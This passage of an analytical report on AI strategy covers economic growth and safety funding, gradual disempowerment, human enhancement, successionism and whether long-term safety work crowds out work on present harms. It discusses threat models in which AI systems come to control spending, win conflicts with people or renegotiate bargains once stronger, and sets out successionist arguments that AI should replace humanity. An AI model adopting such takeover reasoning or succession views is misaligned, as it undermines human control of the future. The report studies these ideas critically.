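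Company surveys show a similar gap. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Profit is an imperfect measure of benefit, since competing firms can pass the gains on to customers as lower prices. Adoption is spreading more slowly outside the largest companies. The share of firms that told the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (both August 2026).

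These figures don't rule out a later surge, because firms often take years to reorganise around a new technology. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* contrasts forecasts that AI will add a few per cent to GDP over a decade with forecasts of explosive growth, and attributes most of the difference to whether the forecasters assume AGI. A gain of 3 per cent equals about a year and a half of ordinary growth. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, that much extra progress would raise humanity's chance of survival by about 0.1 percentage points. The extra wealth from safe AI with modest economic effects may therefore improve safety very little, and AI that transforms the economy brings the danger with it.

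### Profits that pay for the next system

AI companies are also getting richer, but they don't spend the money as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner would. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $65 billion, and The Business Times put OpenAI's at over $40 billion. A company can use the revenue from today's model to train a more capable one, and has to do so to keep its customers.

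Expected profits matter even more than current ones. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, 77 per cent more than the year before and several times what Anthropic and OpenAI earn together. Some of this investment is unrelated to frontier models, but spending on this scale makes sense only if AI becomes much more useful than it is now. Each useful product makes the investment look more worthwhile and brings in more money for the next system. Pursuing the benefits of safe AI first can therefore fund the dangerous AI that the plan was supposed to postpone.

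The same revenue could pay for safety research, and a profitable company can afford a delay that would bankrupt a struggling one. But safety work would have to grow faster than capabilities work. If Aschenbrenner's illustrative numbers applied to a laboratory, it would have to multiply its safety work by about 2.5 each time it doubled its capabilities work to keep the danger constant.

*The economic alignment problem*, a paper in ecological economics, goes further and blames growth itself. It argues that building AGI in an economy devoted to endless growth would amount to training it to pursue exponential growth, and it proposes limiting resource use and treating AI as a commons. The claim about training is weak, because an economy's aims don't automatically become the aims of a system built within it. The paper is more convincing when it argues that competition, profit and speed pull developers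 away from safety, which is true even when their systems do exactly what they're told. Its remedy conflicts with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, since people would stop becoming more willing to pay for safety if the economy stopped growing. Capping the resources that go into frontier AI while letting the rest of the economy grow could reconcile the two.

### Gradual disempowerment

Even if AI never attacks anyone and the benefits do arrive, people could still lose control of the future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how, starting from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they can't function without people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people pass them on.

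The process begins when AI can do more of these jobs better and more cheaply than people. Any one firm could keep its human staff, but it would lose business to competitors that didn't. As wages become less important, people account for a smaller share of income and spending, so companies have less reason to make what people want.

Governments change next. A state that gets most of its revenue from automated industry depends less on its citizens' work, and one with automated police and armed forces no longer has to worry that human soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Officials rely on AI for decisions that few people can follow or challenge. Meanwhile, AI systems produce more of the stories, arguments and companionship that shape what people believe, so even people's wishes become a less reliable check.

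Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. People normally use the law to restrain companies, and public opinion to restrain governments. But companies can use their wealth to influence the law, governments can protect the companies that fund them, and a culture shaped by AI can make both seem normal. Kulveit and colleagues think people could end up unable to secure even their basic needs, without anyone planning it or any AI seizing power in a coup.

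People could keep getting richer while AI systems come to control most spending, so living standards alone would not reveal the shift. Suppose people's spending grows by 2 per cent a year, while spending controlled by AI systems starts at 1 per cent of the total and grows by 20 per cent a year. After about 28 years, people would be 74 per cent richer than at the start but responsible for less than half of all spending.

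The argument is a chain of plausible steps, with no measurement of how likely the whole chain is. The early steps have the best support, because competition already pushes firms to automate. The later steps require people to keep handing over authority after they can see what they are losing. People might instead ask AI systems to warn them about the loss and help them organise against it. That defence depends on those AI systems being aligned, and on people acting before the systems they would need to restrain become too powerful.

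### States that no longer need their people

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) make a similar argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*. The name comes from the "resource curse", in which governments funded by oil or minerals neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing citizens' work. A government that needs skilled workers has a selfish reason to build schools and hospitals. Drago and Laine argue that if AI did the work, states and firms would lose that reason and invest in data centres instead.

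They expect firms to automate by first ending junior hiring and then replacing more senior staff. There is some evidence for the first step. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. It did not find widespread displacement, and a gap among young workers does not show that governments will abandon their citizens.

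The comparison with oil also gives some reason for hope. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy with good public services, partly because it had strong institutions before the money arrived. If that is the lesson, a country needs to decide who will share in AI's profits while workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes. Drago and Laine propose spreading AI's capabilities widely, to make individuals more productive, and strengthening democratic institutions early.

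### Redistribution and bargaining

Redistribution would be cheap if AI made the economy large enough. If output grew tenfold while the workers' share fell from 60 per cent to 5, total wages would fall by a sixth, but a tax of 10 per cent of output would raise as much as the whole economy produces today. *The economic alignment problem* suggests a wealth tax and a universal basic income, which would also keep up demand for what AI produces.

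Such payments would prevent poverty, but they would not restore the influence people had when others needed their work. A government can cut a basic income if its recipients have no means of defending it. Shares in AI companies would be somewhat safer because shareholders have legal rights and can vote on company decisions, but those rights still depend on courts being willing to enforce them.

Others propose that people bargain with the AI systems themselves. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and advanced AIs with different goals would each have reason to strike first if AIs had no legal rights. If AIs could own property, make contracts and sue, they say, both sides could gain from many small trades and would lose all future trades if they fought.

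How well people would do depends on when they make the bargain. Suppose AI systems would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a conflict that destroyed 30 per cent of everything. On average, the AIs would get 42 per cent and people 28. If the two sides avoided conflict and split the 30 per cent this saved equally, people would get 43 per cent. If the AIs later became 95 per cent likely to win a conflict that destroyed only 5 per cent, the same rule would leave people with about 7 per cent. In an economy a hundred times larger than today's, that would still be seven times everything people now produce, so they could be very rich and have almost no say. People would do better to agree on terms early, but the AIs would have a strong incentive to renegotiate once they were stronger. To prevent that, people would need to keep some means of enforcing the agreement.

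## Putting human enhancement first, or leaving it until last

People would have less reason to fear losing their influence to AI if they could enhance their own abilities too. Some writers therefore want a form of human enhancement to come before superintelligence, as a way of surviving it. Others would leave enhancement until last, because a mistake in redesigning people might be impossible to undo.

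The order matters more for some kinds of transcendence than for others. Life extension, which the formal models count simply as a benefit, gives a person more time but leaves the mind as it is. Intelligence enhancement uses genes, drugs or implants to change how well the mind works. Uploading or merger moves some or all of the mind into a machine. Under succession, AI systems replace humanity, and human minds may not continue.

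### Making people smart enough to solve alignment

Yudkowsky and Soares explain their plan in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They think alignment can be solved, but not by today's researchers, who can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems to work. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who kept believing they had learned to make gold, except that a mistake about superintelligence could kill everyone.

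They also reject giving the problem to AI, because an AI able to solve it would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. They would rather give it to smarter people. They argue that humans come "pre-aligned", since even the cleverest share everyone else's basic social motives. Researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice when they were rationalising and learn to expect success only when they were going to succeed.

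The plan begins with a halt to frontier AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares say many enhanced researchers would need years or decades, and could not win a race against the AI companies. They are very uncertain that enhancement would work, but consider it the most promising of several options. They accept that people may worry about a power grab, and to prevent one they would start with visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and have them work in a well-designed institution. Those safeguards matter because many clever people with ordinary human motives have abused power.

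### What the technology can do now

Embryo selection is the method already on sale. A company reads the DNA of several embryos made by IVF and adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to give each embryo a polygenic score. The parents then use the scores to choose an embryo. Live Science (2026) lists four companies that offer this for traits ranging from heart disease to intelligence.

The gains in intelligence from embryo selection are small. Gwern, in *Embryo selection*, estimated that using the best polygenic score available in 2016 to choose among ten embryos would add about 3 IQ points, and that this kind of score could add at most 9. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the gain at about 6 points, which is less than the 8 points by which a person's results differ, on average, between two tests taken a month apart. The company Herasight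 claims 6 to 9 points, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*.

A standard formula shows why the gains are so limited:

gain = 15 × √(R²/2) × k

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the polygenic score explains, and it is halved because embryos from the same parents differ less than strangers do. k is how far the best embryo is above the average one, which is 1.54 standard deviations for ten embryos. If the score explains 12 per cent of the variation, the gain from choosing among ten embryos is 5.7 points. The gain is 6.9 points with twenty embryos and only 9.2 even with a hundred.

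To go further, scientists would have to construct genomes instead of choosing among those that parents produce. Some of the interest in doing so comes from people who worry about AI. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley, convened by the Berkeley Genomics Project, a nonprofit whose co-founder Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has ties to an online community concerned with AI risk. Writing as tsvibt in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he set a target of many people with intelligence seven standard deviations above average, which would occur by chance in about one in a trillion births. He would edit many genetic variants in stem cells or repeatedly select among cells in the laboratory, which he estimates could add about 50 IQ points. The main obstacle is that nobody fully knows how to give such a cell the chemical marks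 on its DNA that a healthy embryo needs.

Fifty points is 3.3 standard deviations, less than half of what he is aiming for. If enhanced children varied as much as other children do, about one in 9,000 would reach the target. Even that may be too optimistic. In a UC Davis article, Emily Merchant says that the latest genetic score for educational attainment explains about 15 per cent of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only 5 per cent among siblings. If genetic scores for IQ also explained two-thirds less of the variation among siblings, the gain would be about 30 points, and only one child in 3.5 million would reach the target. Both estimates assume that genes keep adding to intelligence far beyond the observed range.

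Embryo editing is at an early stage. Tangermann's *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (June 2026) reported that scientists had edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes how Origin Genomics, a New York company, tests its gene-editing tools on stem cells taken from donated embryos. Using edited embryos to make babies is illegal in the United States. Citing the Financial Times, 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026) reported that two American editing startups had closed within a year without announcing a breakthrough, while a third, Preventive, had raised nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman. The startups say they aim to prevent inherited disease. Correcting one faulty gene is much easier than changing the many variants that affect intelligence.

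### How long an enhanced generation would take

The calculations in this subsection are this report's own.

Enhanced children would need about 25 years to grow up and train as researchers. At today's rate of 62 million deaths a year, about 1.5 billion people would die in that time. The technology also has to be developed first. In the online discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a 2026 essay by Benson-Tilsen, one commenter estimates that strong genetic enhancement might take 5 to 10 years to develop with $200 million to $1 billion of funding. Another guesses that it would take about 50 years to get adults with gains of even 20 or 30 IQ points.

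The table allows ten years for developing the enhancement and ten for the alignment research. Its last two columns show the chance that nobody has built AGI by then if governments don't stop AI development, assuming AGI has a 5 or 10 per cent chance of arriving each year.

| Stage reached | Years | Deaths at today's rate | No AGI yet, at 5% a year | No AGI yet, at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
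| Children grown up, if the technology existed now | 25 | 1.5 billion | 28% | 7% |
| Children grown up, after ten years' development | 35 | 2.2 billion | 17% | 2.5% |
| Ten years of alignment research done | 45 | 2.8 billion | 10% | 0.9% |

Current forecasts allow less time than this. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a forecast of October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming AGI arrives this century. Enhanced children born in 2036 would be 14 in 2050.

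Supporters answer that getting enhanced researchers sooner is still useful. Suppose the researchers would end the danger in year 50, and extra money could bring that forward to year 40. That would prevent any catastrophe that would have happened in those ten years. The total risk would fall by about five percentage points if AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, and by about one point if the chance is 10 per cent. These figures assume that AGI without enhancement is always fatal and that the researchers succeed.

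If governments did halt AI, people would have to decide whether a 45-year wait was worthwhile. Suppose the risk of launching superintelligence stays at today's level until enhanced researchers cut it to 5 per cent. About 40 per cent of people now alive would survive the wait, given death rates that rise as today's population ages. If a successful launch gives 1,400 years of life, as Bostrom assumes, the average life expectancy of everyone now alive, including those who die before the launch, would be about 560 years. Launching now would give them a higher average unless today's risk is above about 60 per cent. For humanity as a whole, with a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the wait is worthwhile if today's risk is above about 9 per cent. MIRI's leaders put the risk above 90 per cent, so they have good reason to wait by either measure.

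Enhancing adults could be quicker than engineering embryos. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit for editing genes in adult brains is a gain of two or three standard deviations. He expects more from embryos, but researchers could start with adults who are already exceptional. About 250,000 living people should be at least four standard deviations above average, and a gain of three would bring them to his target. Adults could also consent, and others could judge their character beforehand. But delivering edits throughout an adult brain is difficult, the editing tools can damage DNA, and each experiment could take months or years. Adult enhancement also has no source of data comparable to the millions of living people geneticists can learn from.

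### Smarter people might build dangerous AI sooner

People who become more intelligent might work on AI. Benson-Tilsen says several people raised this objection with him, and he wrote *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) to think it through. He still believes enhancement would reduce the danger, but *HIA and X-risk part 2* collects the reasons it might not.

The first is that AI research may benefit more from extra intelligence than alignment research would. AI researchers can run many experiments at once and quickly see what works, while many alignment problems appear only in systems that don't exist yet. Money and status also draw people to AI research. Speeding up both fields equally wouldn't help either. If aligned superintelligence needs 40 years of work and dangerous superintelligence needs 20, doubling the speed of both means the dangerous kind still arrives first, in 10 years instead of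 20.

A halt changes that comparison. If it cut dangerous research to a tenth of its speed, the 20 years would become 200. Doubling everyone's speed would then bring alignment down to 20 years and dangerous AI down to 100, so alignment would come first. But theoretical AI research needs only ordinary computers and conversation, which makes it harder to regulate than big training runs. It also depends heavily on difficult ideas, so very intelligent people would speed it up more than other kinds of AI research.

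Greater intelligence may also fail to make people much wiser. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. One reader noted that millions of people already have IQs above 145, yet almost none of them work on reducing the risk from AI. This suggests that high intelligence alone does not make people focus on the danger, but it is weak evidence about whether much greater intelligence would help those who already do.

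Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they want a carefully chosen team. Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because restricting it would be impractical and hard to justify. If he is right, people can't count on the safeguards of a small institution, and the halt has to hold against a whole generation of more capable researchers.

### Merging with machines to keep pace

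Supporters of brain-computer interfaces want people to gain abilities as fast as AI does. In slides called *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, McConaghy proposes responding to AI superintelligence by making humans superintelligent too. *We have to Upgrade* calls these interfaces one of the most neglected ways to work on AI safety, and estimates that people have about six years of control left.

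A brain-computer interface uses electrodes to read signals from neurons, passes them to a computer, and can send signals back. Benson-Tilsen writes that implants had fewer than 10,000 connections and that a large effect on problem-solving would probably need more than a million. If each tenfold increase took five years, reaching a million would take at least ten. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from, which would be unsafe with millions of them. No one knows what the computer should do with the signals to make a person think better, either. Benson-Tilsen therefore has more hope for linking areas of the brain, or two people's brains, since neurons can organise themselves to use new connections.

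Even a good interface might not let people keep up with AI. Suppose a researcher spends 80 per cent of her time reading, typing and looking things up, and an interface makes these tasks instantaneous. She would work five times as fast, which is at most half the speed of the AI that Amodei imagines. For her to match that AI, a machine would have to do nearly all of the thinking. Connecting the machine to her would not make it aligned, and if it were misaligned, it would have direct access to her brain.

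Governments could misuse that access too. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Brain-computer interfaces* reports an argument that the technology could make lasting totalitarianism much more likely. A government that could read people's thoughts might find its opponents before they spoke to anyone.

Uploading would remove the limit of biological speed. Scientists would scan a brain, simulate its neurons and then improve the software. But thinking depends on processes in neurons that take longer than about five seconds, and scientists know little about these. Uploading also shares many of the dangers of the AI it is supposed to protect people from, because a partly successful simulation might help someone build AGI or produce a humanlike mind with distorted values.

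### Why some changes should wait

Changing people's minds can also change the values they use to judge the change. Suppose a treatment made people more intelligent but weakened their attachment to their families. Those who took it might sincerely say they were glad, while everyone else thought they had lost something important. Asking more treated people would not settle who was right. This is a strong reason to leave such changes until after a period like Ord's long reflection.

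Ordinary education also changes people's values, and few people would postpone schooling for that reason. But education changes minds gradually, and students can later reject what they learned. A drug that people can stop taking has a similar advantage. A genetically edited child would pass the changes on to her own children, and someone whose brain was destroyed during uploading could never reverse the procedure.

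Even heritable changes would spread slowly at first. About 130 million children are born each year, so a million edited children would be less than 1 per cent of them. If those children suffered unexpected harm, governments could stop the practice before it affected most families, but they could not undo the harm to the children, who had no chance to consent.

Waiting also has a drawback. If people today aren't wise enough to choose humanity's future, putting off every enhancement would still leave them to make the most important decisions. Modest enhancement might help, provided it improved judgement as well as test scores. The case for waiting is strongest for uploading and for large, heritable changes to motivation.

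It is weakest for life extension, although life extension could also affect what people value. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the saying that science advances "one funeral at a time", because older scientists rarely abandon their theories. If people lived for centuries, bad theories and dictatorships might last much longer. Term limits could address part of that problem.

### A brilliant future with nobody in it

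Human enhancement could also destroy what makes it worthwhile. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a society with highly advanced technology but no conscious beings, which he compares to a Disneyland without children. Competition could gradually produce such a society. Uploaded workers who replaced parts of their minds with faster, unconscious software would outperform those who didn't, and eventually no one would be left to enjoy the results.

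An upload could lack consciousness without anyone noticing, because an accurate simulation of a person would say it was conscious, just as the person would have. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix K*, doubts that consciousness could move into a machine at all, because he thinks it depends on a human body and a life among other people. If he is right, a world that uploaded everyone would have killed everyone, while every upload reported that all was well. He may be wrong, but no accepted test could show it. Uploading would therefore risk the lives of the people who did it early, and a society's whole future if everyone did it.

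### Enhancement for a few

Critics quoted in Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026) fear that only the rich will be able to afford genetic enhancement, which would split humanity in two. At present the effect would be slight. Nucleus charges $9,999 for embryo screening, according to 凤凰网, and a gain of about 6 IQ points is small next to wealthy children's other advantages.

A much larger gain, of 50 IQ points, would put an average child ahead of more than 99.9 per cent of people. Benson-Tilsen very roughly estimates that one laboratory method could provide the selection this requires for about $100,000 per child. Offering that to every child born in a year would cost about $13 trillion, more than a tenth of world output. Origo reports that the editing companies claim their technology could cost as little as $5,000 if the law changed. At that price the total would be about $650 billion,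 which rich countries could afford to subsidise.

But lower prices would not make the benefits equal. Merchant says the education score explains almost none of the variation among people of colour. Unless researchers collect much better data, families outside the groups they have studied would gain little even from a free service.

### The case for AI successors

Successionists think AI should eventually take humanity's place. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues for this from four premises: humanity has no single government or agreed plan, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power and resources over time. Sutton concludes that AI or enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us, and he encourages people to see them as offspring to be proud of.

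Daniel Faggella, a writer on AI, is more selective. He wants a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. It would have to be conscious and able to keep developing new abilities and forms of value. Faggella supports international coordination to prevent companies from racing to build whatever comes first. He agrees with many safety advocates about what to do in the next few years, though not about where humanity should end up.

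Sutton's argument supports at most the claim that succession will happen. Ageing has been inevitable so far too, but few people think doctors should speed it up. His first step is also weaker than it looks, because countries can restrain a technology without agreeing on everything. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui went to prison for three years after announcing the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and NPR describes gene-editing babies as still largely taboo. Restraining AI would be harder because there is much more money in it.

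The comparison with children has limits too. Parents pass on their biology and spend years teaching their children, and they would hardly be proud of children who killed them. AI systems may inherit some of our culture, but that doesn't ensure they will care about us.

Faggella's standard avoids some of these objections, but nobody can test whether a system meets it. A system could seem conscious without being so, or start out worthy and later remove its own consciousness to become more efficient. People could not take back control if they later discovered the mistake.

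One writer who is sympathetic to succession estimated the probability that AI successors would have each of six traits that would make them valuable, including being conscious, caring about others and getting bored with endless repetition. Multiplying these probabilities gave a 46 per cent chance that successors would have all six, which he lowered to about a third because he had probably left some traits out. The same method gave a chance of about 4 in 10 million that they would have none. But multiplying assumes that the traits are independent. If there were a one-in-ten chance that training would produce none of them, the chance of a worthless future would be at least one in ten.

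He also valued a future run by successors close to us in temperament at 70 per cent of the best possible one. If a third of possible successors are that good and the rest are worthless, succession is worth on average about 23 per cent of a human future. In the survival model, the best wait is 38 years if an AI takeover counts as a total loss, and it would fall only to about 35 years if a takeover were worth 23 per cent. If only people alive today count, a succession that kills everyone is worth nothing, however good the successors are.

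## Whether attention to one goal takes it from the others

People are already pursuing all three goals at once, whichever they think should come first, and the same researchers, money and public interest could serve any of them. Crowding out happens when effort or attention spent on one goal leaves less for another. People worried about AI's present harms blame this on talk of extinction, while people worried about extinction blame it on products and profits.

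In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) considered whether the two kinds of work compete for media attention, money or talent. She saw some competition for media attention, but thought that alarmist articles about superintelligence had mostly led AI researchers to dismiss the subject, and she would have been happy for journalists to write about today's systems instead. She saw little competition for money, describing the two budgets as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much", because donors such as Elon Musk were particularly interested in advanced AI and would not have funded much else in the field. She also thought that longer-term safety was too small a field to drain talent from elsewhere, and that it attracted people with different motives from those who work on algorithmic bias.

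Krakovna was comparing two kinds of safety work several years before ChatGPT. AI companies now also have to divide their engineers and computing power between safety and products, and governments have to decide which AI problems to legislate on. As Häggström noted, one cause takes from another only where the total supply of a resource is fixed, and whether it is fixed depends on the resource.

### The distraction charge

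Four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, argued in a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema* that making the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority would take attention from surveillance, disinformation, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. Governments pass only so many laws a year, they argue, academics can study only so many problems, and funding follows whatever society treats as a priority. They also consider extinction very unlikely, because AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations. Automating all of that would take a long time, and people could intervene at each step.

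They don't want research on existential risk to stop, and they accept that some of it helps now, such as work on detecting manipulation by AI systems. But they claim that putting existential risk first may weaken efforts against known harms, while putting known harms first does not weaken efforts against existential risk.

The asymmetry doesn't follow from limited attention, which would make the two causes compete with each other. It holds only if work on present harms helps prevent extinction but work on preventing extinction doesn't help with present harms, and their own example of manipulation research shows that it can. They also compare AI to an asteroid strike, on which society sensibly spends little, but that comparison depends on how likely each risk is. Ord puts all natural existential risks together at about 1 in 10,000 per century, while the AI researchers in the survey Jones cites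 gave median estimates of 5 or 10 per cent for AI.

Richards and colleagues are more convincing about particular rules. Limiting the public release of AI models might keep dangerous systems away from reckless people, but it could also make models harder for outsiders to examine and help a few companies keep a monopoly. The two camps could want opposite laws on this, even if legislators had time to address both sets of concerns.

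Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, that the conflict comes from how people set priorities. They accept that work on present accountability and work on long-term safety could inform each other. They think this fails when people multiply even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future lives, because no present harm can outweigh the result. A bigger budget wouldn't solve that problem, since people using the same calculation would put the extra money towards preventing extinction too.

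This criticism applies to Bostrom's 2003 argument, in which reducing existential risk by one percentage point outweighs ten million years of delay. It doesn't apply to the case for safety that counts only people now alive, for whom a 1 per cent chance of extinction means about 82 million expected deaths. People can also object to the risk on grounds of rights, as Häggström does when he asks who consented to it.

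Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies because it doesn't threaten their current business. Grants for research on extinction may not threaten it, but a ban on superintelligence or a cap on computing power would cost the companies far more than most accountability rules. Their best point is that disaster could also come more slowly, with human rights violations weakening democracies until governments can no longer cooperate against a catastrophe. If that is likely, protecting rights today also improves humanity's chances of survival.

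### What headlines do to public concern

Public attention is the easiest of these resources to study by experiment. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to fit them to the results afterward. They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1 in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2 that May, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3 in June.

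In each study, one group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, or what impact they would have. In Study 3, participants gave all three ratings.

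The table shows how much the existential headlines changed ratings of AI's immediate risks, compared with reading nothing.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of these seven numbers are positive, but they would be negative if stories about extinction distracted people from immediate harms. Most are too small to distinguish from chance. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so three or four would probably have passed the usual 5 per cent test even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 was statistically significant.

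The best evidence for distraction in the data is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051). Study 3 did not reproduce it. Based on the published p-value, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with Study 3's result. The two studies weren't identical, since Study 2 included Britons and had each person rate one statement of each kind, while Study 3 had Americans rate all the statements.

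The existential headlines made participants more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But they still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes, more cautiously, says in a University of Zurich article that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The experiments measured opinions after a single reading, and months of news coverage may have a different effect. They also let people rate every risk as highly as they liked, whereas a minister with time for only one bill has to choose. Because the distraction claim is largely about legislators, researchers and funders, the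 experiments leave much of it untested.

Stories about extinction may not hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced sustained public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises more in response to messages about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Campaigners concerned about extinction might therefore win more support by talking about present harms. But people worried about jobs might demand laws about jobs, which may do nothing about superintelligence.

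### Where the money goes

Charitable funding for AI safety has grown quickly, as Krakovna hoped it would. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that the donor adviser Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024, and that the funder Macroscopic plans to give $100 million in 2026. The forecast *AI safety philanthropic capital* implies that the whole field received about $217 million in 2025.

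Loi and colleagues cite the $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research as evidence that the AGI story influences where resources go. The figure doesn't show where the money would have gone otherwise. A donor who cares mainly about the far future might have chosen pandemic prevention over audits of biased algorithms. Safety research is more likely to crowd out near-term work when a foundation or government agency must divide one fixed budget for AI and society between the two.

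Work on long-term AI safety and work on present harms both receive very little money compared with AI products. Judging by figures Tom's Hardware reported, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta invested about $410 billion in 2025, or roughly $1,900 for every charitable dollar that went to AI safety. The comparison is rough, because the companies also pay for their own safety work and some of their investment has little to do with advanced AI. But moving every charitable dollar from long-term safety to work on present harms would hardly change how much society spends on controlling AI compared with building it.

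The success of AI products could also pay for much more safety work. *AI safety philanthropic capital* expects future donations to come mainly from the shares of Anthropic's founders, which it values at $78.3 billion, and from the OpenAI Foundation, which it values at $221.5 billion. Together they would meet a target of $6.84 billion a year, about 30 times the 2025 total. If the forecast is right, the safety field's budget will depend on the value of the companies the field is supposed to restrain. A funder whose wealth would collapse if governments halted frontier AI has a reason not to fund campaigns for a halt.

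### Researchers and engineers

Donors can increase a budget faster than universities and companies can train researchers. In the same forecast, the field can't absorb the full $6.84 billion a year until 2033, because it won't have enough skilled people. Until then, extra money may do less for safety than persuading capable people to change jobs, and each of those people leaves other work undone.

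*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) gives a clear example of security work taking staff from other work. In early April the company began a security drive that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer.

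For those months, the company staffed safety work by taking people off products. It could not hire and train 150 suitable engineers in a few weeks, so the supply was fixed. But the transfer was temporary, and much of the work also served customers, who want a reliable service that protects their data. This episode is weaker evidence about alignment research, because securing a company's computers is a different job from making its models pursue the right aims.

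Companies can also lose safety researchers. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling superintelligence, lost both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August, including the cofounder John Schulman. Such departures are evidence about one company's priorities, but they don't show that the field has shrunk, because researchers who leave can continue the same work elsewhere.

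### Computing power

Leike's complaint was partly about computing power. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023) announced the team and promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the company never kept the promise. About six unnamed sources told Kahn that the team received far less than 20 per cent and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. It disbanded the roughly 25-person team less than a year after announcing it.

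Leike's public statement that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power supports the sources, who could have been disappointed employees with a grievance. Most of the sources thought the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as OpenAI's head and lost the influence he had used to argue for the team's share. One said it had existed from the start. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and within a quarter, chips given to one team were not available to another.

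The promise was also poorly defined. One source said nobody told the team whether it meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the final year. In each case the percentage referred to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would amount to a smaller share of the company's total as that total grew. The next table assumes, for illustration, that the total started at the July 2023 level and doubled each year.

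| What the promise meant | Share in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5% every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
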